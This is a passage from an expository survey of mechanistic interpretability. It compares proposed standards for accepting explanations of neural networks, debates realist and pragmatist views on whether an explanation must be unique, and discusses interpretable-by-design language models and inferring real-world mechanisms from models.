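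Varying the method and the model separately helps show which one a bias comes from. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) studies whether attribution methods favour certain kinds of words or positions in a sentence. It compares methods on the same trained model, then repeats the comparison on ten models trained from different seeds. If only one method favours the first word of a sentence, the preference probably comes from the method. If every method does so on the same model, the model may be responsible, although the methods could also share the bias.

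Averaging feature-importance scores over several models can answer a different question from explaining one model. Suppose a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches. One model may rely on the centimetres and another on the inches, with equally good predictions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that averaging scores over a balanced set of independently trained models gives such features equal importance, which makes the result stable. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) finds that the models must be trained independently for averaging to cancel their arbitrary reliance on one feature or the other. The average is a sensible description of what the data support, but a bank that uses the model based on centimetres would be wrong to tell a customer that the measurement in inches also affected the prediction.

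Disagreement across models therefore doesn't necessarily count against an explanation of any one of them. The retrained versions of GPT-2 needed fewer attention heads than the original for the same grammatical task, so an explanation that names two heads can be right about one network even if it is wrong about another that behaves the same way.

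## Proposed standards for accepting an explanation

Several positive results can share the same mistake, so researchers need a rule for deciding which results are enough to accept an explanation. They have proposed various rules and tried the statistical ones on real networks, but hardly any of the others.

### Explaining a network at four levels

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, object to studies that stop after finding a component with a causal effect. Neuroscientists had the same problem with speech. They had long known which brain circuits were involved, but understood what the parts did much better once they had hypothesised the steps of the computation.

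An explanation should therefore cover four levels, which the paper illustrates with a language model recalling that Paris is the capital of France.

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computational problem | What does the system do, and why? | Complete a fact, given a subject (France) and a relation (capital) |
| Algorithm | By what steps? | Raise the scores of words linked to "France" and to "capital", combine the scores, pick the highest |
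| Primitive operations | Out of which basic operations? | A memory of pairs, where a key detects a pattern and a value supplies associated information |
| Implementation | In which parts of the network? | MLP or attention layers |

Each level of explanation constrains the others. If a transformer cannot solve the problem described at the top level, that description is wrong, regardless of what experiments at the lower levels seem to show.

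Vilas and colleagues also ask for severe tests, meaning tests that a false explanation would probably fail. Researchers can find out how severe a test is by trying it on a system whose design they know. At a minimum, the explanation should predict something different from what an untrained network would do, and researchers should compare it with plausible rival explanations. In the dispute over group operations, for example, reversing the signs of a neuron's inputs looked like strong support for cosets until Wu and colleagues got the same results from networks in which cosets were no use.

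This standard would rule out an explanation that only names a location. It would not settle a conflict between two complete explanations, because it has no threshold for acceptance and a severe test requires someone to think of the rival first. Filling in all four levels also takes a lot of work, although Vilas and colleagues accept incomplete interim sketches. They apply the framework to published work on factual recall but report no new experiments. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) likewise calls the existing standards ad hoc, and proposes formal axioms that take account of how a network's parts fit together.

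### Requiring the same effects in every language

Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes a rule that does give a yes or a no. One example is a model that translates into French and has to choose between a masculine, a feminine and a gender-inclusive form, such as the pronoun "iel". Suppose researchers think they have found the circuit that carries the gender requirement. They vary the language of the original sentence, keep its meaning fixed, and run four kinds of test:

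1. Remove the circuit. The model's preference for the inclusive form must fall by at least a set amount.
2. Transplant the circuit's activations from a sentence with a different gender requirement. The preference must move in the predicted direction.
3. Transplant them from a sentence with the same meaning in another language. The preference must hardly change.
4. Transplant the activations of a different circuit, one that only registers the language. Again the preference must hardly change.

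The score is the share of tests that give the predicted result, and it must reach a threshold η in each language. A circuit that scores 0.95 in English, 0.93 in German and 0.70 in Spanish averages 0.86, but it fails if η is 0.8. Researchers register the acceptable results in advance. They choose η by running the same tests on placebo circuits, such as random ones, and setting it at a level that few of these reach.

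The rule would catch a circuit that works only in English, and with other settings it could catch something like the refusal feature that failed outside the chat format. Despite its name, the rule varies the settings, not the methods. All four tests replace activations, so they could all go wrong for the same reason. If the circuit differs between languages, a learned map translates activations from one language to the other, and we have seen that such a map can perform some of the computation itself. The placebo circuits would reveal this only if researchers trained maps for them in the same way.

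Redundancy could make the first test reject a circuit that the model uses, because backup heads can hide the effect of removing it. It could also let two paths pass if both are always active and each contributes half of the effect. Long acknowledges that passing does not make a circuit unique, and that the tests need a lot of computing. The paper names models, datasets and competing methods for an evaluation but reports no results, so nobody knows how many published circuits would pass.

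### Five kinds of validity and five tiers

Mechanistic Validity, a framework that its makers publish as a website and last updated in May 2026, does require different methods. It covers claims that a certain component carries out a certain computation in a certain model, and it separates five questions:

- **Construct validity:** is the claimed mechanism defined clearly enough for a test to refute it?
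- **Measurement validity:** is the instrument reliable, and does it score higher than a baseline?
- **Internal validity:** does the evidence show that the component causes the behaviour?
- **External validity:** does the result hold for other prompts and other models?
- **Interpretive validity:** does the description go further than the evidence?

The verdict on an explanation has five tiers, and it can be no higher than the weakest answer allows, however strong the answers to the other questions are. For instance, an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.48 gives an explanation very little support if random directions score 0.44.

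The framework's main example is induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, these attention heads attend to the earlier "B" and raise the score of "B" as the next token. The table follows the claim that two heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small do this.

| Tier | What it adds | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A clear claim, a prediction that could fail and a measurement | The heads show the expected attention pattern |
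| 2. Causally suggestive | Removing the component does more damage than removing random ones | Removing the heads impairs copying |
| 3. Mechanistically supported | The component is sufficient, its effect is specific and the result replicates | The framework counts sufficiency and specificity as shown |
| 4. Triangulated | Methods with different weaknesses agree, and the result holds on new prompts or model sizes | Attention patterns, weights, training history and ablation agree, in three sizes of GPT-2 |
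| 5. Validated within a stated scope | Researchers know what every component does, and a new numerical prediction comes true | Both still open |

Tier 4 depends on what counts as a different method. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4*, replacing activations with averages and replacing them with resampled values is closer to repeating one method than to using two, because both rest on the same assumptions about interventions. Analysing the weights, by contrast, needs no prompts, so a badly chosen set of prompts cannot distort its results as it can distort those of an ablation. The probability calculation requires this kind of independence, although nobody can prove that two methods have it. If someone later finds a shared assumption, the claim drops back to tier 3.

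The example verdict also cites an overlap of 0.72 between the heads that people identified by hand and those that an automatic search found by patching. If the people also relied on patching, this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The framework summarises the results of several methods by taking the components that all of them find, which it calls the robust core. This makes sense when each method adds its own errors to one true circuit, but it fails when the network has spare pathways. In the network where A and B each copy the input, one method might return A and another B. The core would then be empty, although the network uses both.

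A claim can also receive one of two verdicts outside the tiers. It is disconfirmed if a specific prediction fails or the result turns out to be an artefact, and underdetermined if the evidence is about equally likely under rival explanations. "Underdetermined" would have been the right verdict on the group networks once there were two accounts of them. An auditor who had read only the first account might well have given it a high tier, because they would have had no rival to compare it with.

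Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* holds that nobody can game the framework, because no amount of one type of evidence can take a claim to the top tier if other types are missing. Researchers could still choose convenient prompts or a weak baseline. The framework also contradicts itself. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* ranks "triangulated" above "mechanistically supported", whereas Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* reverses that order and adds that no published work has reached the top tier. Yet Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* gives a small transformer trained on modular addition as an example that has. Two careful auditors could therefore disagree, and nobody seems to have tested how often they would. The framework also requires the most work of these standards. Tier 4 alone requires at least two methods and three testable predictions, two of them confirmed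 by different methods, plus everything in the tiers below.

### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

A much cheaper demand is that researchers write down what they are assuming. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, take the idea from econometrics, where stating assumptions did not end disputes but gave people something definite to argue about. They want any paper that makes a causal claim to do five things:

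1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how sensitive the result is to it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails.

For the 2022 circuit in GPT-2, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that intervening does not activate parallel ones, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues reported conflict with the second assumption, but readers had to make that connection themselves.

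Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Eight of the ten wholly or partly substituted a validation score, such as faithfulness, for an argument that the score supports the causal claim. The other two were critiques of existing methods. In a second audit, of 30 papers, none had a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 substituted a score for the argument, depending on how the auditors resolved disagreements.

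These numbers deserve little weight. One person coded the first ten papers, which were not a random sample. In the second audit, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they would have missed any relevant section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions (a kappa of 0.26). Lin and Liu point out that the case for disclosure does not depend on the exact count.

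If the assumptions had been listed, readers would have known about dormant pathways and that SAE features may not be the network's own units. But authors can't list an assumption that nobody has thought of. They may also paste in standard wording, so Lin and Liu propose that reviewers check whether the assumptions and tests have substance. Nobody has yet tried the rule on a set of papers to see whether it changes their conclusions.

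### Matching the wording to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) focus on how claims are worded in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They sort claims by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, using refusal as their example.

| Rung | Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
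| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt that the model wrongly answered, a certain change would have caused a refusal | The change would have worked on this prompt | It would work on other prompts |

They consider claims on the third rung largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a single edit, because researchers can rerun a network on exactly the same prompt with the edit in place, whereas a doctor cannot rerun a patient's illness with a different treatment. Researchers still have to decide what to hold fixed.

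In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. In 53.5% of cases, the wording could be read as making a claim at least one rung higher than the method supports, and usually just one. The share falls to 47% if we excuse conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Language models did most of the coding and agreed with one another only moderately, and a check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections in 16% of them. The study also placed "encodes" on the top rung, although many researchers use the word to mean "can be decoded from". Joshi and colleagues present the result as a measure of how easily readers could be misled, not as evidence that the findings are wrong.

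Rewording takes almost no effort and would stop people from presenting a successful probe as a mechanism. But it would not prevent carefully worded claims that rest on misleading experiments. For example, "Swapping the value along this direction changes the verb" accurately describes an intervention even when the direction is a parasite feature.

### Guarantees that survive repeated checking

A false claim can also be accepted by chance. He and colleagues tested the usual practice of estimating how often sets of attention heads carry the answer and announcing success if any estimate clears the threshold. Claims that were false by half a percentage point passed 38% of the time with 100 prompts per set, and 16% of the time with 2,000. This happens partly because the best of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

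Researchers also tend to look at results as they come in and stop when the numbers are good. The sample-size formula given earlier for Asiaee's confidence intervals does not allow this, because it assumes researchers fixed the number of tests in advance. Asiaee also provides intervals that hold simultaneously after every test, so researchers can stop whenever the evidence seems sufficient.

The more efficient version works like a series of bets. To find out whether a circuit's true average score could be m, we start with an imaginary capital of 1 and bet on whether the results will be above or below m. Each result B multiplies the capital by

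1 + λ(B − m),

where λ is the size of the bet, which we must choose before seeing the result. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. We can therefore rule out any m for which it does. Suppose m is 0.9, λ is ½ and every test gives a perfect score of 1. The capital grows by 5% each time, so 62 perfect results in a row rule out 0.9.

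On the name task in GPT-2 small, this method needed 102 tests to certify that a 13-head circuit restores at least 90% of the model's performance on average, while a simpler bound needed 1,875. But a three-head circuit met the same 90% threshold after 110 tests, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer one circuit to the other.

Asiaee also lets researchers concentrate on the interventions most likely to expose a failure, then reweight the results so that the estimate still refers to the original mix of tests. This approach is more useful for finding failures than for certifying success. For one compressed digit classifier that was already very faithful, it raised the number of tests needed from 64 to 131.

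The guarantee covers only the tests that researchers chose. Another compressed classifier agreed with the original network in about 98% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 56% when the chance was 50%. Both figures are sound estimates, but each applies only to its own swap rate. Asiaee says that the method solves the estimation problem but leaves open whether the explanation captures the right causal structure.

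### One witness or every smaller set

He and colleagues ask how many tests a claim about a mechanism must cost. Let α be the acceptable risk of endorsing a false claim. Let D be the average amount of information per test that separates the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. No method that is sure to certify a true claim in the end can then need fewer than

ln(1/α) / D

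tests on average. If D is zero, no number of tests is enough. This is the position of someone who can observe only the inputs and outputs of two networks that behave identically.

Suppose the claim is that a particular set of heads carries the answer more than 90% of the time, and we accept a 5% risk of error. If the true rate is 95%, D is about 0.017 and we need at least 180 tests. If the true rate is 91%, we need more than 5,200. Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of tests needed.

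The work needed also depends on the logical form of the claim. Researchers can show that some set of at most three heads is enough by finding one such set, which He and colleagues call a witness. To show that no smaller set is enough, they have to rule out every head on its own and every pair. He and colleagues measured this difference in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, using the name task, recall of capital cities and multiple-choice questions.

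| Claim | What researchers must test | Interventions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Some small set of heads is enough | One set that works | 32 to 45,000 |
| No single head is enough | Every head | About 1,000 |
| No pair of heads is enough | 56,280 to 165,600 pairs | 100,000 to 300,000 |

The smallest number of pairs is for a model with 336 heads. That model has about 6.3 million sets of three heads, so ruling them out at around two interventions per set would take over 12 million interventions.

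Before the live tests, he and colleagues registered each claim of the first kind, along with the candidate sets and a predicted cost. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, and the cost fell within the predicted range 89% of the time, against a target of 80%. No other proposal here has been tested as thoroughly on language models. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two halves together gave an exact circuit size. Recalling capitals takes two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but three in both a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

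This would catch claims of minimality based on a search that ended without ruling out smaller sets. Even when we know the exact minimum size, we still don't know how many sets of that size would work. The asymmetry probably affects safety audits too, because one confirmed example is enough to show that a model has a hidden bad tendency, while the claim that it has none covers every tendency it might have.

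### Registered predictions and baselines

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, requires researchers to derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism and register it before generating the test data. They must then intervene on the mechanism with proper controls and check that the claim holds under new conditions without readjusting anything. In a trial on small recurrent networks, the registered prediction had 97.8% precision and 92% recall across 300 new networks. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. These rejections are the best argument for the rule, since it is easy to adjust a threshold after seeing the data. However, training 300 copies of a large language model is impractical, so the first step would need a substitute that requires less compute.

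Several of these proposals include null baselines. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) points out that a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without a reference point, and introduces formal tests for properties such as minimality. Removing 20% of the connections in two published circuits made little difference to how well they matched the model. A useful reporting rule would also require researchers to state what they randomised, because shuffled labels and random weights expose different errors.

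*FlyHack* (2026) bases a similar rule on a model of the fly's visual system whose connections follow a map of the real wiring. Even with that constraint, the circuits that met the criterion differed between trained copies of the model and depended on how a circuit was represented. The paper recommends stating the model family, intervention, circuit representation and trained copy for which each claim holds. This takes little effort, and it would have made the conflicting circuits for GPT-2's name task easier to compare. Mahale's rule for regulatory filings is stricter, since the conclusion must hold under most of the choices that an analyst could defend.

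### Public auditing and the trouble with checklists

Peer reviewers usually judge a paper once, before many of its problems are found. Lan and colleagues complain that later corrections are scattered across blog posts, social media and private messages. They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and partial findings at any time, and where guidelines stay open to debate and revision. Each claim would link to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and the platform would warn people following the claim if one of these failed. For example, the entry for the original claim about the 2022 circuit would have changed when Miller and colleagues showed how much the circuit's score depends on the type of ablation.

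The platform could catch errors that nobody knew to look for when the work was published, if people use it. Checking other people's work takes time and earns little prestige, so Lan and colleagues suggest public portfolios that give credit for reviews and replications. They have not yet gathered users or tested the idea. They draw on precedents from better established fields, such as minimum reporting rules for gene-expression experiments and a system for grading the quality of medical evidence.

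Some researchers may object that standards will stifle a young field. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal and easy to remove. They are more concerned that passing a checklist could make a study seem more rigorous than it is. They want guidelines to be one consideration among many.

Stander and colleagues' study of group networks could have met nearly every item on a list of good practices, even though its interventions turned out to be weak evidence that the networks used cosets. An entry that reads "causal intervention: yes" does not record whether the intervention could have failed. It would be more useful to write down, before the experiment, what result the best rival explanation predicts.

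## Whether an explanation needs to be unique

Comparing an explanation with its best rival matters most if only one of them can be right. Realists think this is usually true, because a trained network contains a structure that a correct explanation captures. Pragmatists regard explanations as tools and accept having two that do the same job. Other researchers would avoid the dispute by building models whose computation people can read directly.

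### A structure for explanations to match

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the realist view. They start from the fact that networks succeed on inputs absent from their training data. To do this, a network must have learned regularities from that data, much as someone might learn the equation for a pendulum instead of storing its position at every moment. These regularities leave a structure inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal description of the network's behaviour in terms of this structure its ur-explanation, and conclude that it is unique.

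A candidate explanation has to specify the intermediate results at each layer, and it is faithful to the extent that they match the network's activations on the inputs of interest. We can rank competing explanations by how closely their intermediate results match these activations, even if their final outputs are the same.

Researchers can't check an explanation directly against the ur-explanation, so they need some other reason to think they are close to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument, which they credit to Hilary Putnam. Satellite navigation relies on the theory of relativity, and if that theory were badly wrong, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that its predictions kept coming true. Similarly, a network's success on new inputs would be a miracle if its internal structure corresponded to nothing in the data. It would also be a miracle if an explanation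 correctly predicted the activations at layer after layer but had nothing to do with the ur-explanation.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen answered the original argument in 1980 by comparing theories to species. He argued that the success of current theories isn't surprising, because scientists abandoned the ones that failed. Interpretability researchers also discard explanations that fail their tests, so it isn't surprising that the published ones pass. A realist can reply that selection explains success only on the tests used to select the explanations. Continued success on new tests would still need an explanation, which is a good reason to register predictions in advance.

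A more serious problem is that the argument better supports the claim that a good explanation exists than the claim that there is only one. The two readings of the hand-built XOR network combine the same three hidden units, so both match the activations perfectly at every layer. A realist could say that both describe one computation, h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃, and that this computation is the ur-explanation. But that formula is only the network's own arithmetic. For a language model, the equivalent would be a record of every calculation it performs, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that such a record is always available but rarely illuminating.

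A useful explanation has to simplify, and they accept that the best simplification depends on the reader's existing concepts and goals. They endorse the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that we can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. After these concessions, the realist can still say that there are facts about the network for an explanation to get right, but it is much harder to say that only one explanation gets them right.

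### Whether people could understand the right explanation

Even a unique explanation would be of little use if nobody could understand it. A network might rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which people cannot grasp however well they are explained. Their principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that such concepts are not a serious obstacle. The weak version is that people could understand most of the important behaviour of a system like today's networks, given enough time and good tools, and the strong version is that they could understand all of it.

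They consider the weak version necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, but they offer no argument that it is true and leave open how to define the class of systems it covers. Joshi and colleagues cite some encouraging work in which chess grandmasters improved by learning concepts that researchers had extracted from a chess-playing network. This shows that people can learn some of a network's unfamiliar concepts, but not that they can learn most of them. The conjecture also doesn't address uniqueness, since people might understand several rival explanations equally well.

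### Ranking rivals by their virtues

If several simplifications fit the network, we need grounds for preferring one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect such grounds from the philosophy of science. They call them explanatory virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three of them the most important for choosing between explanations:

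- **Fruitfulness:** the explanation gives a high probability to data that nobody had when proposing it.
- **Simplicity:** it posits few things, has a short description, or follows from a short program.
- **Being hard to vary:** no small change would improve its balance of accuracy and complexity.

The last virtue uses the score

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if explanation E is true, and k(E) is the complexity of E. An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers its score. Suppose an explanation takes 40 bits to state and gives the data a log probability of −10, for a score of −50. Adding an exception for some awkward cases takes another 12 bits and raises the log probability to −6. The score falls to −58, so the exception isn't worth having.

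Requiring an explanation to be hard to vary is a sensible guard against patching up a failing one, but it does not guarantee a unique explanation. The definition compares an explanation only with similar ones, so two very different explanations can both be hard to vary. We could compare their scores, but the result would depend on how we measure complexity. Counting components has failed to identify a single circuit in some networks. Counting the things an explanation posits is also crude, because one enormous lookup table would count as simpler than three short rules.

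Description length avoids that problem but depends on the language. One XOR formula uses "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁", and the other uses OR and NAND. In a language with AND, OR and NAND gates, the first formula takes four gates and the second takes three. Replacing NAND with "but not" and NOT reverses these counts. Switching between general-purpose languages changes a description's length by at most a fixed amount. This hardly matters for very long explanations but can easily reverse the order of two short ones, which are the kind people mostly want.

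Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that choosing sparse autoencoders by description length, instead of by the number of active features, avoids unwanted feature splitting and makes the explanation unique. They acknowledge that the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is an open question.

Of the methods they assess, they are most positive about proofs that use an explanation to guarantee a level of accuracy, because these measure accuracy and simplicity together. Jaburi co-wrote the study that applied such proofs to the group networks. Someone applying the virtues would have preferred that study's account to the two earlier ones, because it explained the matrices and the cosets together. But the virtues, like severe tests, help only once someone has thought of the better account.

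### Explanations as tools

Van Fraassen would regard simplicity as a reason to use a theory but not to believe it. He thought that science aims for theories that are right about everything observable, and that we can accept such a theory without believing in the unobservable things it posits. He also thought that an explanation answers a why-question, whose meaning depends on which alternatives the asker has in mind. "Why did GPT-2 write 'Mary' instead of 'John'?" is a different question from "Why did it write 'Mary' instead of a word that isn't a name?", and as we have seen, the answers can involve different circuits.

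Neural networks are an unusual case for this view because researchers can observe every activation. They still can't directly observe the features and algorithms that their explanations posit. A pragmatist can treat these as useful tools for predicting what the network will do, and so doesn't need to decide which of two equally useful tools is real.

Méloux and colleagues hold a version of this position, in which the best explanation is an objective matter once someone has defined the explanatory task. The purpose determines which questions the task includes. Researchers need questions about ordinary runs to describe a network, about new kinds of input to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and about interventions to control it. If two explanations answer all the relevant questions equally well, we can use either.

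We can test this with two explanations that make the same predictions for every input tried so far. Suppose a network screens a company's emails for fraud. In the emails researchers have tried, every unknown sender asks for money and no known sender does. Explanation A is that the network flags unknown senders, and explanation B is that it flags requests for money.

| Sender | Asks for money | Prediction of A | Prediction of B |
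|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Yes | Flag | Flag |
| Known | No | Pass | Pass |
| Known | Yes | Pass | Flag |
| Unknown | No | Flag | Pass |

If only one ordinary email in 1,000 belongs in the last two rows, the wrong explanation will be right for 99.9% of ordinary emails. The rival explanations are therefore interchangeable for estimating how many emails the network will flag next week. But a criminal who takes over an employee's account will send the kind of email in the third row. If A is true, someone who believes B will wrongly expect the network to catch it.

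Random testing could easily miss the difference. The chance that 1,000 random emails include none from the last two rows is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and it takes about 3,000 emails to reduce it to 5%. A researcher who has both explanations in mind can do much better by writing one email from the third row and running the network on it, because any result will show that at least one of the explanations is wrong.

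This shows the weakness of the pragmatic position: people have to know in advance which questions matter, and the dangerous input is often one that nobody thought to include. It also shows the best defence, which is that a pragmatist doesn't need to choose between A and B before testing them. Méloux and colleagues suggest keeping a probability for each candidate explanation, then asking whichever question would reduce the uncertainty most. Someone who had already settled on A because it seemed simpler would have had less reason to write the decisive email. The defence fails only when nobody has thought of the rival explanation, which is a problem for realists too.

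Joshi and colleagues don't reject the recent trend towards judging interpretability by measurable practical results, but they want researchers to say which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart and when a practical success should carry over to new conditions. What we can identify depends on the interactions available to us. In their example, two iron filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals that one is magnetised. If sentiment and topic always change together in our texts, for example, a practical success with a "sentiment" direction should carry over to other texts where they do, but we have no reason to expect it where they don't.

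This is a modest demand, and it removes much of the disagreement. Realists would still want to narrow down the remaining explanations, while pragmatists would ask whether the differences between them could affect anything they care about. The dispute over patched subspaces was partly about this, since a direction can be good enough for changing the output and still mislead people about how the network works without patching.

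### Building models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. If a simple explanation matched a black box perfectly, it could replace the black box. An explanation that doesn't match perfectly is wrong about some cases, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

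Rudin's argument uses the fact that many different models can be about equally accurate on the same data. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. She argued that if the set of accurate models is large, it probably includes at least one that people can understand, so we often don't have to give up accuracy to get one.

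The same fact creates a difficulty for her proposal. Suppose two simple lending rules are equally accurate, one based on income and the other on time in the current job. Both are fully transparent, but a rejected applicant would get a different reason from each, and might have been accepted under the other rule. Transparency ensures that the reason is true of the rule the bank used, but doesn't justify the bank's choice of rule. It does let people see that there was a choice and argue about it.

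It is less clear that large language models can be made readable without losing accuracy. Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B so that the contributions of named concepts add up to each word's score, and they compare its average benchmark scores with those of open models of similar size.

| Stage | Steerling-8B | Range of other models | Average of other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 51.6 | 48.2–67.3 | 57.8 |
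| After instruction tuning | 33.6 | 27.9–55.4 | 45.4 |

The gap is about 11% of the other models' average before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and 26% after it. The two rows use different benchmarks and slightly different sets of models, so the gap may not have widened. We also cannot attribute the whole gap to interpretability, because the other models used more computing power for training and different data. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concepts, and concluded that the concepts reduce performance only slightly and that this reduction does not grow with scale.

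Putting concepts into the computation did not automatically make them easy to control. After the main stage of training, the researchers tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its activations. For roughly a third of the concepts, the module's own measure of the concept stayed near zero however large the addition was. They traced this to the absence of such interventions in training, and steering improved after they added a short training stage that included them.

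### Whether this escapes the problem of many models

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that equally accurate models can give contradictory explanations for the same input. They propose fixing in advance the list of concepts, the rule for adding up contributions and the way to represent a missing word. Each training run will still produce different weights, but the explanations will all use the same terms.

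For a single finished model, this solves part of the problem. Each word's score has one exact breakdown into concepts, so this last step has only one explanation. But two models that share a vocabulary can still have different explanations. Suppose the word "goal" gets a score of 4 in models from two training runs. In the first model, "sport" contributes 3 and "competition" contributes 1, while in the second, "sport" contributes 1 and "competition" contributes 3. Both breakdowns are exact, but removing "sport" from the sum would lower the score by 3 in the first model and by only 1 in the second.

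The training makes such differences less likely but doesn't rule them out. The model learns from labels when a concept is present in a text, but the labels don't directly specify how much the concept should add to each word's score. If two concepts usually occur together, the data leave some freedom in how to divide the contribution between them. We could measure this by training the model several times from different seeds and comparing the contributions. The main training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours, so it would be more practical to start with the smaller models.

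The fixed vocabulary also doesn't cover a large part of the model. Because no list made in advance could capture everything in a text, the model learns three times as many concepts without labels as it has named ones. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to a prediction, but that figure includes the unlabelled ones. People would have to interpret these after training, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder, and another run might not learn the same ones.

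A developer can therefore get a reliable account of how one model combines its named concepts, which post-hoc methods can't guarantee. This account doesn't show that the model's way of making a prediction is the only reasonable one, because the data may allow several.

### From the model to the world

Scientists often train a network on data about a natural phenomenon and then explain the network to learn about the phenomenon. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are optimistic about this approach. They extend the no-miracles argument to suggest that as networks predict better, their ur-explanations capture more of the true structure of the world.

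In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) deny that this follows. Scientists judge a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens in the world, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison tests whether the model reaches its predictions the same way the phenomenon produces its outcomes. Oh and Jin argue that this gap would remain even if the model were perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful.

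A staircase light controlled by two switches illustrates the argument. Flipping either switch always changes whether the light is on. If we label the switch positions suitably, the light is on when exactly one switch is in position 1, so its state is the XOR of the two positions. Inside the wall, two wires connect the switches. One carries current only when the first switch is in position 1 and the second is not, and the other only when the second is in position 1 and the first is not.

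Suppose a network predicts the light perfectly by computing OR and NAND and combining the results. A faithful explanation of the network will mention OR and NAND. But if we concluded that some wire in the wall carries current whenever at least one switch is in position 1, we would be wrong, even though the explanation is faithful to the network. Making the explanation unique would not help, because the mistake is inferring the wiring from the network's computation.

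Oh and Jin distinguish two claims that scientists might base on such an explanation. The stronger claim is that the phenomenon actually works this way, which the model and its explanation can't establish by themselves. The weaker claim, that it might work this way, still needs some outside support, such as an established theory or evidence from similar systems, because otherwise the explanation may describe only a convenient trick for predicting the data.

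A realist could object that a network that predicts well under enough different conditions must reflect the structure of what it predicts. This objection has some merit. If we cut one of the two wires, the light will come on in only one of the two cases. A network that also predicted the results of cutting either wire would need to contain some information about which wire does what. Oh and Jin's conclusion is therefore most convincing for models trained only on passive observations. But someone would have to cut the wires to collect the training data for such a network, and that experiment would be direct evidence about the wiring.
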